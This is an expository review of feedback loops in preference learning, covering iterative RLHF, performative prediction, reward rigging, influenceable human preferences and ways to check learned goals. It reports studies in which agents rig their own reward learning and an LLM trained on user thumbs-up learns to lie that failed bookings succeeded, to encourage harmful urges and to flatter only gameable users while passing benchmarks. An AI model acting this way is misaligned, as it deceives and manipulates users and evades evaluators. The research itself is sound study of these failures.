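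The weights probably contributed little. A long answer's probability can change enormously during training, so a few comparisons would dominate the total. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest model instead of the original one. In a separate test with a single run per version, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without correcting the reward model.

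The weighting did work on a small artificial problem with two-dimensional actions, where the researchers left the weights unflattened. The procedure came close to the best possible result, while the standard method stalled. But reweighting can only emphasise answers that the old model wrote. If the current model has developed a new behaviour, no old comparisons cover it.

### Letting the system supply the labels

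Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, update a language model and its reward model without new human judgments. They first train the language model against the current reward model. Then they pair an answer from before this training with one from after it, label the newer answer as better, and retrain the reward model on such pairs, mixed with comparisons labelled by the original reward model.

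Two updates of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its win rate on an instruction-following test, adjusted for answer length, from 23.1 to 54.1 per cent. Three updates against a fixed reward model raised it to 47.2 per cent. The reward model's average accuracy on a standard test rose from 84.7 to 87.0 per cent. Nearly all of this gain came from questions that require reasoning, where accuracy rose from 86.4 to 95.7 per cent, while other categories changed little or fell slightly. The updated reward model also gave better results than the original when used to train a different language model, so at least some of what it learned was not specific to the model it was updated with.

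The labels are pseudo-labels, and they rest on an assumption close to the matching assumption. The newer answer counts as better because the system trained itself to produce it. If the old reward model overrated flattery, the newer answers would flatter more, and the new reward model would learn to rate flattery even higher. Shi and colleagues discard only the pairs where the old reward model strongly preferred the earlier answer, and they use the same reward model to decide which version of the language model to keep. Neither check uses an outside opinion, and the researchers warn that over-optimisation may occur if the process continues without limit. The test results, judged by a GPT-4 model rather than by people, show that the starting reward model was good enough for two updates.

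*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a related method that updates the reward model at every training step. It sorts the current answers into good and bad by the reward model's own scores and leaves out the ambiguous ones. This removes the reward model's uncertain judgments but keeps its confident mistakes.

### How a loop with correct labels can still go wrong

Repeated rounds of training can make a system worse even when every label is correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a language model that keeps learning to produce answers its reward model overrates. The reward model then retrains mostly on such answers. If it is too simple to represent what people value, fitting these answers may distort its scores for others, and the language model learns to exploit the new errors.

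Ordinary training ignores the fact that today's answers become tomorrow's training data. Gauthier and colleagues add a term for this. For a reward model trained on squared error, a simplified version of the adjusted score is

r̃(y) = r(y) − c (r(y) − U(y)) × |∇r(y)|²

U(y) is the true value of answer y to the person, c is a constant, and |∇r(y)|² measures how strongly retraining on y would change its score r(y). Suppose a padded answer has a score of 8 and a true value of 5, while a concise one has a score of 7.6 that equals its true value. If c|∇r|² is 0.2 for both, the padded answer's score drops to 7.4 and the concise one's stays at 7.6, so the concise answer now ranks higher.

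Nobody knows U in practice, so the researchers estimate the error from the reward model's latest change. If retraining on people's choices lowered an answer's score, the model had probably been overrating it.

In a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model, the standard method approached the best answer and then drifted away, whereas the corrected method reached it. The drift was particularly likely when the network was too small, and the standard method worked much better with a larger one. The methods were also tested on a language model with 1 billion parameters, with another language model judging the answers to 817 questions. Leaving out ties, the corrected version won 63 per cent of comparisons against the standard one when the correction used the true preferences, and 55 per cent when it used an estimate of them. That test compared only finished models, so it does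 not show that the standard loop got worse with repetition. Training could also adjust only the final layer of the reward model, which makes collapse unusually likely.

These results conflict less with those of Wolf and colleagues than they may seem to, because the training methods differed. In the simulation by Gauthier and colleagues, the reward model trained on only the 50 most recent samples. The best version in the four-round study kept every comparison and restarted the language model each time, so the reward model didn't lose what it had learned about earlier answers.

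A loop can also exaggerate preferences that it has learned correctly. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. If P_ij is the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j, and μ_j is the probability of sampling j for comparison, the trained model satisfies

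π(i) ∝ π_ref(i) × exp(b Σ_j P_ij μ_j)

where b sets how aggressive the update is. As an illustration, suppose there are two possible answers, people prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, and b = 5. The sum is then 0.1 higher for A than for B, whatever the sampling, so each update multiplies the odds of A by e^0.5, or 1.65.

| Probability that the model gives answer A | Reference stays at the original model | Reference moves to the latest model |
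|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 round | 62% | 62% |
| After 5 rounds | 62% | 92% |
| After 10 rounds | 62% | 99% |

A mild preference becomes a near certainty even though every comparison was honest. Chen and colleagues prove that sampling from the latest model can widen such gaps further when there are more than two answers. If preferences form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, an aggressive loop can oscillate instead. When the model mostly writes A, C wins the most comparisons, so the model moves to C, then to B, and back to A. The researchers also identify conditions that guarantee stability, which limit how aggressive the updates are and how much the loop relies on its own recent outputs.

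### Looking for options the system would not have offered

Sampling from the current model reveals its current mistakes, but *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that the samples are still limited to what the model produces. A better style of answer that the model almost never writes gets few or no comparisons, just as a film that a recommender almost never shows gets few ratings. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that seeking out unusual answers should be worthwhile because people can usually recognise a good new answer more easily than they can produce one.

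In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested a system that updates its reward model and language model as choices arrive. It estimates how uncertain each reward is and uses that uncertainty to explore. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a system trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. The researchers extrapolate that the advantage would grow to a thousandfold at a million labels. The method combines several changes, so the tenfold reduction in labels can't be attributed to exploration alone.

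### Three kinds of retraining compared

The brain decoder, the robot arm and the preference model all retrain on data they helped produce, but the person contributes to that data differently in each case.

| | Brain decoder retrained on its own output | Shared-control policy retrained on executed motion | Preference model retrained on its system's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's contribution | The label, which is the movement it decoded | A share β of each movement | All the options |
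| The person's contribution | The neural signal, including corrections to a cursor they can see | The remaining share, 1 − β | The choice between the options |
| Errors that shrink | None if the decoded movement is the label. Misread directions, if the software infers the target from the whole path | The error in the goal, by a factor of β per session, while the person keeps pushing | Wrong scores for options that the system now offers |
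| Errors that persist | Faults that the person has learned to steer around | Errors small enough to tolerate, and every error if β = 1 | Wrong scores for options it never offers, and mistakes that raters share |

A decoder trained on its own output needs a second source of information. For speech, this can be the prompted and confirmed sentences that *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) describes, or knowledge of which sentences are likely. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023), a language model uses that knowledge to correct the decoded text, which then serves as training labels. The labels can still contain errors, so the method stops each update early to avoid fitting them. *CFSPMNet* (2026), a system that reads scalp recordings from stroke patients, accepts its own label only if the decoder is confident and the signal resembles known patterns for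 the labeled movement. It checks both because a decoder can be confident and wrong, particularly after a stroke has changed how the brain produces the signal.

Every comparison gives a preference model information from the person as well as from the system. The system writes the answers, but its own rating of them doesn't enter the label, because the person can reject the answer it rates higher. New comparisons therefore help even though the system influences what is compared, and they are often more useful than old comparisons of answers that the system no longer writes.

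Suppose the reward model overrates padded answers and predicts that they will beat concise ones 88 per cent of the time, a score difference of 2. The original dataset contained hardly any padded answers, so nothing in it contradicts the prediction. After training, the language model often pads its answers. In 100 new comparisons between a padded and a concise answer, people choose the padded one 40 times. The score difference that best fits these choices is ln(40/60), or −0.4, so retraining reverses the ranking. The language model exploited the reward model's mistake, and this produced the padded answers that let people correct it. If the newer answer had automatically counted as the better one, as in the method of Shi and colleagues, retraining would have strengthened the mistake.

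New comparisons can correct the reward model only if the two answers differ in the feature it misjudges. Comparisons reveal only differences in score, so once the model pads every answer, people's choices don't show whether they like padding. This can happen gradually if each round makes the model's answers more alike. Gauthier and colleagues avoid it by drawing one answer in each pair from a fixed reference model, and keeping the comparisons from earlier rounds has a similar effect. It also helps to keep a few comparisons from each round out of training. If people reject the answer with the higher score more often in each round, the reward model is losing accuracy on the answers that now matter most. If they reject it less often, the reward model may have improved, or people may have come to like what the system writes.

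## Allowing for guidance that changes what the person wants

The discussion of retraining so far has assumed that the person's goal stays fixed, but the system's behavior may change it. A person whose robot arm keeps setting the cup down too close may start to want it there, and someone who reads padded answers every day may come to expect padding. The retrained system then matches its user better each week, partly because the user has adapted to it.

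In a hypothetical example, a person wants the cup 20 centimetres along the counter, and the robot's learned goal is at 0. As in the fixed-goal illustration, the arm comes to rest at βg + (1 − β)h in each session, where g is the robot's goal and h is the person's. The person's goal then moves 10 per cent of the way towards that resting point. The robot retrains on the executed motion, so the resting point becomes its new goal.

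With β = 0.9, the first session ends at 2 centimetres. The person now wants 18.2 and the robot heads for 2. The second session ends at 3.6, after which the person wants 16.7. Each session multiplies the gap between the two goals by 0.9β, and they meet at

20 × (1 − β) / (1 − 0.9β)

| Blending weight | Where both goals settle, training on executed motion | Where both goals settle, training on commands |
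|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 18.2 cm | 19.0 cm |
| β = 0.9 | 10.5 cm | 18.3 cm |
| β = 1 | 0 cm | 18.2 cm |

In every case, by the final sessions the arm stops exactly where the person wants it, the person has no reason to push, and the model predicts the next session without error. The records of those sessions would look the same if the person had wanted 10.5 centimetres all along.

When the person's goal was fixed, a robot trained on executed motion eventually learned it for any β below 1. Here slow learning does lasting damage, because the person adapts while the robot is still learning. Training on commands works better because the robot catches up after one session, provided the person pushes in proportion to the distance left. The robot's first guess also matters. If it had started at 40 instead of 0, with β = 0.9, the same person would have ended up wanting 29.5 centimetres. Only the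 early records show that the person once pushed towards 20, so an engineer who deletes old sessions as out of date would lose that evidence.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A theory of this kind of feedback comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Let D(w) be the distribution of data that appears once a model with settings w is in use, and let ℓ(z; w) be the model's error on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average error on the data it brings about:

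PR(w) = E[ℓ(z; w)], with z drawn from D(w)

Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced. Retraining stops changing the model at a stable point, where the model is already the best one for the data it produces. The stable point can differ from the best point, which is the model with the lowest performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same arithmetic applies to a recommender. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a person watches a thriller on Friday with probability 0.6 + 0.2 × the predicted probability, because a high prediction puts the thriller at the top of the screen. If the model predicts 50 per cent, the actual probability is 70 per cent. If the model is retrained to predict 70 per cent, the actual probability rises to 74 per cent. It rises to 74.8 per cent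 after the next retraining and eventually settles at 75 per cent.

| | Stable point | Best point |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of watching | 75% | 83% |
| Actual chance of watching | 75% | 77% |
| Average squared error | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The best point has the lower error even though its prediction is 6 points too high, because the exaggerated forecast makes the person's Fridays less variable and so easier to predict. "Best" here means best for the predictor, and the calculation doesn't account for whether the person wanted more thrillers.

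Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, split the performative risk into two parts. If the current data come from a model w₀, then

PR(w) = Risk(w, D(w₀)) + [Risk(w, D(w)) − Risk(w, D(w₀))]

The first term is learning, or fitting people as they are now, and the bracket is steering, or moving them to where the error is smaller. When the recommender goes from 75 to 83 per cent, its error on the current data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944, so it has learned nothing. Steering then lowers the error by 0.0111, which more than offsets that rise.

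Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if people react mildly enough to the model. The condition is ε < m/M, where ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, m measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, and M measures how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εM/m, and the stable and best points lie close together when ε is small. Stronger reactions can prevent convergence. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

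This theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That is not true in the kitchen, where the person carries a changed goal into the next session. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the reaction depend on the population's current state as well as on the model, and find conditions under which retraining still reaches an equilibrium. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), such an equilibrium requires that users have stopped adapting and that the model is the best one for the data it led to. In the kitchen, every spot where the two goals coincide meets both requirements, so the outcome depends on the robot's first guess. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend in any way on all the models deployed so far. But stability guarantees only that the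 model fits the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data there never give evidence against the model.

Accuracy can even rank a harmful system above a helpful one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Doctors give those patients extra care, fewer of them return, and the predictions look wrong because they helped. A model that predicts death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and when the patient dies the prediction looks right. The review covers a dispute over whether designers should welcome these performative effects or cancel them out. Cancelling them out would also remove the benefit of the extra care.

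### Rigging and influencing what a system learns

The robot in the kitchen changes the person's goal by accident, but a system that plans ahead may benefit from changing it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while collecting reward from it. They describe the learning process by P(R | h), the probability it gives to each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations.

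The process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ_h P(h | π) E[R | h],

is the same for every policy π that the agent could follow. Otherwise the agent can rig it. A stricter property is being uninfluenceable. The reward function must then depend only on facts about the environment μ, which the agent discovers but can't alter:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process may still be influenceable. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, a child adopts the career recommended by the first parent they ask. Banking is easy and gives a reward of 10, while medicine is hard and gives a reward of 1.

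| What the parents would answer | Kind of learning | Why |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and banker and doctor are equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each answer is an independent coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | The odds are even whoever the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

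An agent that can rig its learning will accept a penalty to do so. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her and ends with 9, because asking the father leads to a reward of 1. Asking the father and then taking the same career would have been better whichever career is right, because it avoids the penalty. In a small grid world where both parents would say doctor, a trained agent learned never to ask. It remained uncertain which career was right and went for the money, which gave it 4.9 by its own estimate but −0.1 by the correct reward.

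Unriggable learning can go wrong too. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. This choice doesn't rig the learning, because the reward is still equally likely to be for white's victory or black's. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

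The assistance games of the first section are uninfluenceable as long as the person's θ is fixed, because the robot cannot change it. This no longer holds once guidance can change θ. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to define the goal counterfactually. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it has an incentive to write the reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it is instead told to maximise the reward the person would have written had nobody switched it on. In the kitchen example, the counterfactual goal is 20 centimetres, whatever the person says now.

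### Whose preferences count

The counterfactual remedy settles in advance that the untouched preference is the right one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat that as an open question. In their formalism, a person's cognitive state θ covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and it changes along with the world:

P(s_t+1, θ_t+1 | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

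Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, so two versions of the same person can score the same action differently. The system influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

In their example, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob currently scores this at −100, but once he is a conspiracy theorist he scores it at +100 and wants more, so no policy is best for both his current and his changed self. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet even if it makes him unhappy, and he will hate the life once he has it.

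The two obvious standards for judging the guidance are what the person wanted before it and what they want after it. The system hasn't influenced the earlier preferences, but the person has since lived through the results and may know more. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards, each of which would be reasonable if there were no arguments for the others.

| Whose preferences count | The case for it | Where it fails |
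|---|---|---|
| The present self's, at every moment | That self is living through the moment | Converting Bob pays off from the third step |
| The final self's | Hindsight is usually better informed | Converting Bob pays off at once, as the earlier Bob has no vote |
| The initial self's | Changing a preference seems to earn nothing | It holds people to old wishes and drives Derek into a life he hates |
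| Those the person would have had without the system | It leaves room for natural growth | It gives up on helping people grow further, and still pushes Derek |
| The present self's, with all influence forbidden | No manipulation is possible | Often the only permitted policy is to do nothing |
| The present self's, looking one step ahead | The system can't plan to exploit a later change | Clickbait pays off immediately, and the system is less capable |
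| One privileged set, chosen as correct | It works if the choice is right | Somebody has to choose, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| All of them, so that no self is worse off than without the system | It allows influence that everyone agrees is good | One dissenting self can block everything |

Current methods already determine which self's preferences count when a person changes, although nobody chose the methods for that purpose. A recommender that adds up clicks uses the present self at each moment. RLHF comes close to using the final self, because raters judge finished answers. Learning a reward model once and then training against it for a long time uses the initial self. Periodic retraining doesn't solve the problem, because a person whose preferences the system has locked in will restate them when asked again.

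Changing the system's planning horizon does not prevent unwanted influence either. A short horizon removes influence that raises rewards only later, but it encourages clickbait, which loses people's trust over time. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a changed person would on average give higher rewards than the unchanged person could, a system that adds up the rewards given at each moment will have an incentive to change them once its horizon is long enough.

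### Language models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether systems learn to steer people. The researchers trained a safety-tuned model with 8 billion parameters on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users, retraining it after each round of conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When users described a dangerous urge and rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them.

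The test closest to a shifting goal involved users who were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying a drug. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. They then had a good experience and gave better ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but they think a model could learn which users are likely to have a good short-term experience and encourage only them.

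In another experiment, only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy conversations were gameable, meaning that harmful flattery could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and flatter them, while behaving properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although it improved the test scores. Using a second model to find and remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

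All of those users were simulated. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million real conversations with the assistant Claude, using automated summaries to protect privacy, for signs that an exchange could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases got a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably give such responses lower scores. Some users sent messages that the assistant had written and later regretted it. One said "it wasn't me". The study is observational, so the ratings may partly reflect a real wish to let someone else decide.

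Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found a weaker preference for flattery in data from paid raters and public voting. In two of three datasets, people chose the answer that agreed more with the user more often than the one that agreed less, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, which sampled people in five countries, the margin was 1.5 points. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid moral claims, public voters favoured the answer that agreed more by 23.4 points, while the international raters slightly favoured the one that agreed less.

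A weak average doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues' result, because their model needed only a small group it could recognise. A model normally has no information about individual paid raters, so it can't tailor its answers to each one, but a deployed assistant with a memory has information about its user. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. The danger is therefore greatest where feedback comes from the person the system remembers, which would also seem the best arrangement for learning that person's goals.

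### Models and preferences that move together

Neither the simulations nor the conversation logs follow a person's preferences over many rounds of retraining. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model such a loop. In each round a model generates candidates, users pick the ones they like, and the model trains on the picks. If p_t(x) is the probability that the model produces item x, then

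p_t+1(x) = (1 − η) p_ref(x) + η p_t(x) H_t(x)

Here η is the share of training data that comes from the model itself, p_ref is a fixed set of reference data, and H_t(x) is how strongly users' choices favour x. A list of numbers v_t represents the users' preferences, which drift towards the model's average output φ̄ at a rate δ:

v_t+1 = (1 − δ) v_t + δ φ̄(p_t+1)

Without reference data (η = 1), the loop can end with the model producing only one item and the users preferring that item. This can happen with any item that starts far enough ahead of the others. With enough reference data, there is only one possible outcome, whatever the starting point.

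In the main experiment, simulated users picked images from the output of a generator covering ten classes. The users at first preferred aeroplanes, which rose from about 10 per cent of the output to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When the users preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output. When 90 per cent of the training data were evenly mixed real images, all ten classes kept nearly equal shares.

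These runs mostly show a loop exaggerating a preference that the users already had. The drift rate was 1 per cent a round, so at least 82 per cent of the users' original preference remained after 20 rounds, and Wei and colleagues report that changing the rate left the takeover much the same. The theorem guarantees far less than the experiment found. At the strength of choice used in the runs, its condition would allow less than one part in ten billion of the training data to come from the model, though the researchers note that their constants describe the worst case.

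Reaching the same outcome from every starting point has both benefits and drawbacks for the person. Someone who loves aeroplanes and someone who loves cats end up with the same model and the same tastes, and whoever chose the reference data chose those tastes.

The result is different if the reference data are the person's own unassisted records. In the kitchen with β = 0.9, suppose half the weight in each retraining goes to sessions recorded before the arm started helping, when the person wanted 20 centimetres. Their goal dips to 17.4 after three sessions and then returns to 20, as does the robot's. Any fixed share of such records brings both goals back eventually. The drawback is that the records would also reverse the change if the person had moved the cup for a good reason. Carroll and colleagues raise the same objection to relying on the initial self.

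### Can any criterion recognise good influence?

People often want to be influenced, as when they take lessons or ask for advice. Carroll and colleagues note that influence may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. A useful criterion would allow such changes in what a person wants and rule out those that only make the person easier to predict.

The table compares three changes against a baseline of the same equipment with its guidance switched off. In the first, the assistant points out that the counter is wet at 20 centimetres, and the person starts putting the cup at 10 so that it won't slide off. In the second, someone who disliked jazz signs up for music lessons with an assistant and comes to love it. In the third, the person gets used to where the arm stops. The comparison assumes that the goal model records why the person wants the cup in a certain place (so that it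 is within reach and unbroken).

| Criterion | Warned about the wet counter | Comes to love jazz | Gets used to the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retrained model fits the person | Met | Met | Met |
| The later self approves | Met | Met | Met |
| The goal is what it would have been without guidance | Met | Not met | Not met |
| No version of the person is worse off than without guidance | Met | Not met | Not met |
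| Beliefs are accurate, and judgements and actions fit the person's values | Met | Met | Met |

Every change, including Bob's conversion, meets the criteria of good fit and later approval. The two middle criteria can separate honest advice from habit only because the goal model includes the reason for the goal. If it held just a position, as the robot's does in the illustration, the warning would look like any other shift from 20 to 10. The two criteria also depend on the baseline. If someone can't place the cup without the arm, the no-arm baseline is that the cup isn't placed, and their earlier self would accept almost any spot over that.

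The last criterion, adapted from Sharma and colleagues, flags Bob's case because his beliefs have become false. It does not flag the case of the person who got used to the arm, since they have acquired no false beliefs and where a cup stands is hardly a matter of deep values. That may be the right result for a cup, but it would be less comfortable for a news feed that gradually narrowed what someone cared to read about without telling them anything untrue.

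No row distinguishes the love of jazz from the habit, because they differ in how the change came about, which one person signed up for and the other never noticed. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions score actions and states but not changes from one set of preferences to another, and they suggest adding preferences about such changes.

A designer can approximate this by asking people early on, before the system has had much chance to shape their answers, which kinds of change they want help with and which they want the system to avoid. Another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, Alice, does this unprompted. For her health, she tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but she later asks it to order fast food and forget the rule. The assistant can tell from her instruction that she foresaw this moment, but not whether she has since changed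 her mind for a good reason. It would have to ask her, and how it asks could influence her answer.

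## Checking the learned goals against unassisted behaviour

When a robot arm helps someone place a cup, a goal model fits equally well whether the person wanted the cup where the arm stopped or just got used to it stopping there. Testing the model on held-out records doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the system was steering in those sessions too.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how badly such a test can mislead. They used 200 excerpts from New York conversations about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt with themes from a list of 20, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked alone, and others saw themes suggested by a language model. Including repeat runs with a second model and a second set of conversations, 410 people produced more than 7,000 annotations.

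| | People working alone | People who saw GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's suggestions that the crowd also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's score when the crowd's labels count as the truth (1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its score rose because the people whose labels were treated as correct had seen its answers. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first plausible answer one sees. An analyst who counted themes in the assisted labels would conclude that these New Yorkers often based their decisions on data, a theme hardly anyone had noticed without the suggestions.

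The usual safeguards didn't help much. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI left the overlap in the same range. Reviewers spent no less time than people working alone, passed simple comprehension checks about as often, and felt more confident. They also agreed with each other more, with all five endorsing 8 per cent of GPT-4's suggestions when working alone and 28 to 38 per cent after seeing them. *JABER* (2026) points out that quality control that assumes independent judgements will mistake agreement caused by a shared bias for evidence that a label is right.

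The suggestions may have improved some labels. The experiment can't rule that out because the task is subjective and has no answer key. Specialists might also have resisted the suggestions more than these crowdworkers did. But the score would rise whether the suggestions improved the labels or only swayed the crowdworkers, so we can't use it to judge whether the model is any good.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the right answers. Reviewers caught 82 per cent of the misspelt numbers but only 31 per cent of the errors that required applying the rules in the instructions. When they had to type in the right value after rejecting a figure, they accepted more wrong figures and rejected fewer right ones. People who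 liked AI missed more errors than sceptics, and a cash bonus made no real difference. So the corrections in a log depend on the reviewer's attitude and the design of the form as well as on the system's mistakes.

### Three people behind the same record

Suppose the person in the kitchen originally wanted the cup 20 centimetres along the counter, and the goal model now estimates that they want it at 10. The person may still be pushing towards 20, may want 20 but have given up pushing, or may have come to want 10. With β at 0.9, the arm stops at 10 or 11 in all three cases, so the model's predictions look good. The available tests differ in which of these cases they reveal.

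| Test | Still pushing towards 20 | Wants 20, has stopped pushing | Has come to want 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold guidance in random sessions | Revealed | Revealed | Missed |
| Vary the guidance at random | Revealed | Revealed | Missed |
| Score predictions only on overrides | Revealed | Missed | Missed |
| Restart from a wrong goal | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Ask before showing a suggestion | Revealed | Revealed | Missed |

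### Withholding guidance at random

The software leaves the guidance off in a random sample of sessions, say 5 per cent, chosen before they start. The engineer then compares what the person did in those sessions with what the goal model predicted.

A similar method exists in medicine. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers scores that predict who will fall ill. Like the hospital predictions in the previous section, these scores influence treatment and so change the outcomes they predict. A score refitted to those outcomes therefore underestimates the risk of people whom doctors have treated. The paper proposes withholding scores from the doctors of a randomly chosen group, the holdout set, and training the next version on that group alone. Patients who received a score but happened to go untreated can't replace this group.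 Unassisted sessions can be used to train a goal model or to check it, but the same session shouldn't be used for both.

How many sessions does a check need? As an illustration, take a recommender with 2,000 sessions. Its goal model predicts that people will pick a documentary 75 per cent of the time, and in guided sessions they do. Withholding recommendations in 5 per cent of sessions gives 100 unassisted ones. If people choosing on their own pick a documentary 60 per cent of the time, the standard error of the measured rate is

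√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 4.9 points.

The model's 15-point error is about three standard errors with 100 sessions, and a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would catch it 86 per cent of the time. The same test would catch a 5-point error only about one time in six. Catching an error of size d (as a fraction) four times out of five takes roughly (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6 × 0.4 / d² sessions.

| Error in the goal model | Unassisted sessions needed | Share of 2,000 sessions |
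|---|---|---|
| 15 points | about 84 | 4% |
| 10 points | about 190 | 9% |
| 5 points | about 750 | 38% |
| 2 points | about 4,700 | More than there are |

A 5 per cent share therefore reveals large errors but gives little evidence about small ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, which would raise the 5-point figure to about 1,280. The formula also assumes that sessions are independent. If ten people each contributed ten of the 100 sessions, and the correlation between one person's choices were 0.2, the 100 sessions would provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

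People also change their behaviour when they expect to lose help. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, ran a trial in which software developers submitted tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. As a result, METR judged its estimate of how much AI sped up the work unreliable. A goal model checked this way would be tested only on tasks that people are willing to do alone.

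METR disallowed AI on half of the tasks, so making only 5 per cent of tasks unassisted should give people less reason to avoid the draw. The software can also make the draw after the person has begun a task, and count abandoned sessions instead of dropping them. It should draw for one task at a time. In METR's earlier trial, developers received several assignments together and chose the order, and *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) notes that they might have saved the tasks without AI for when they had more energy. Someone whose writing assistant is off may also open another chatbot, and the log would not show that they had help.

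If the arm's guidance has led the person to want the cup at 10, withholding the guidance won't reveal the change, because they will still put the cup there and the model will pass the check. Detecting the change requires records of the person from before the guidance started, or a comparison group who never had it. METR considered randomising people instead of tasks, but expected this to put off even more of the keenest AI users and to detect effects less reliably.

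### Varying the guidance

An engineer who can't switch the guidance off can often change its strength, β. For example, the software can draw β at random for each session from 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and log the value. If the robot heads for 10 centimetres and a person who wants 20 pushes in proportion to the distance left, the arm stops at 17, 15 and 13 centimetres respectively. These points lie on a straight line that reaches 20 at β = 0, so the engineer can recover the person's goal without an unassisted session.

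This version of the check fails when the person has stopped pushing, because the arm stops at 10 whatever β is. Varying the robot's target as well fixes this. If the software sometimes heads for 5 or 15 and the arm stops there every time, the person isn't steering, whereas a person who wants 10 will push back towards it.

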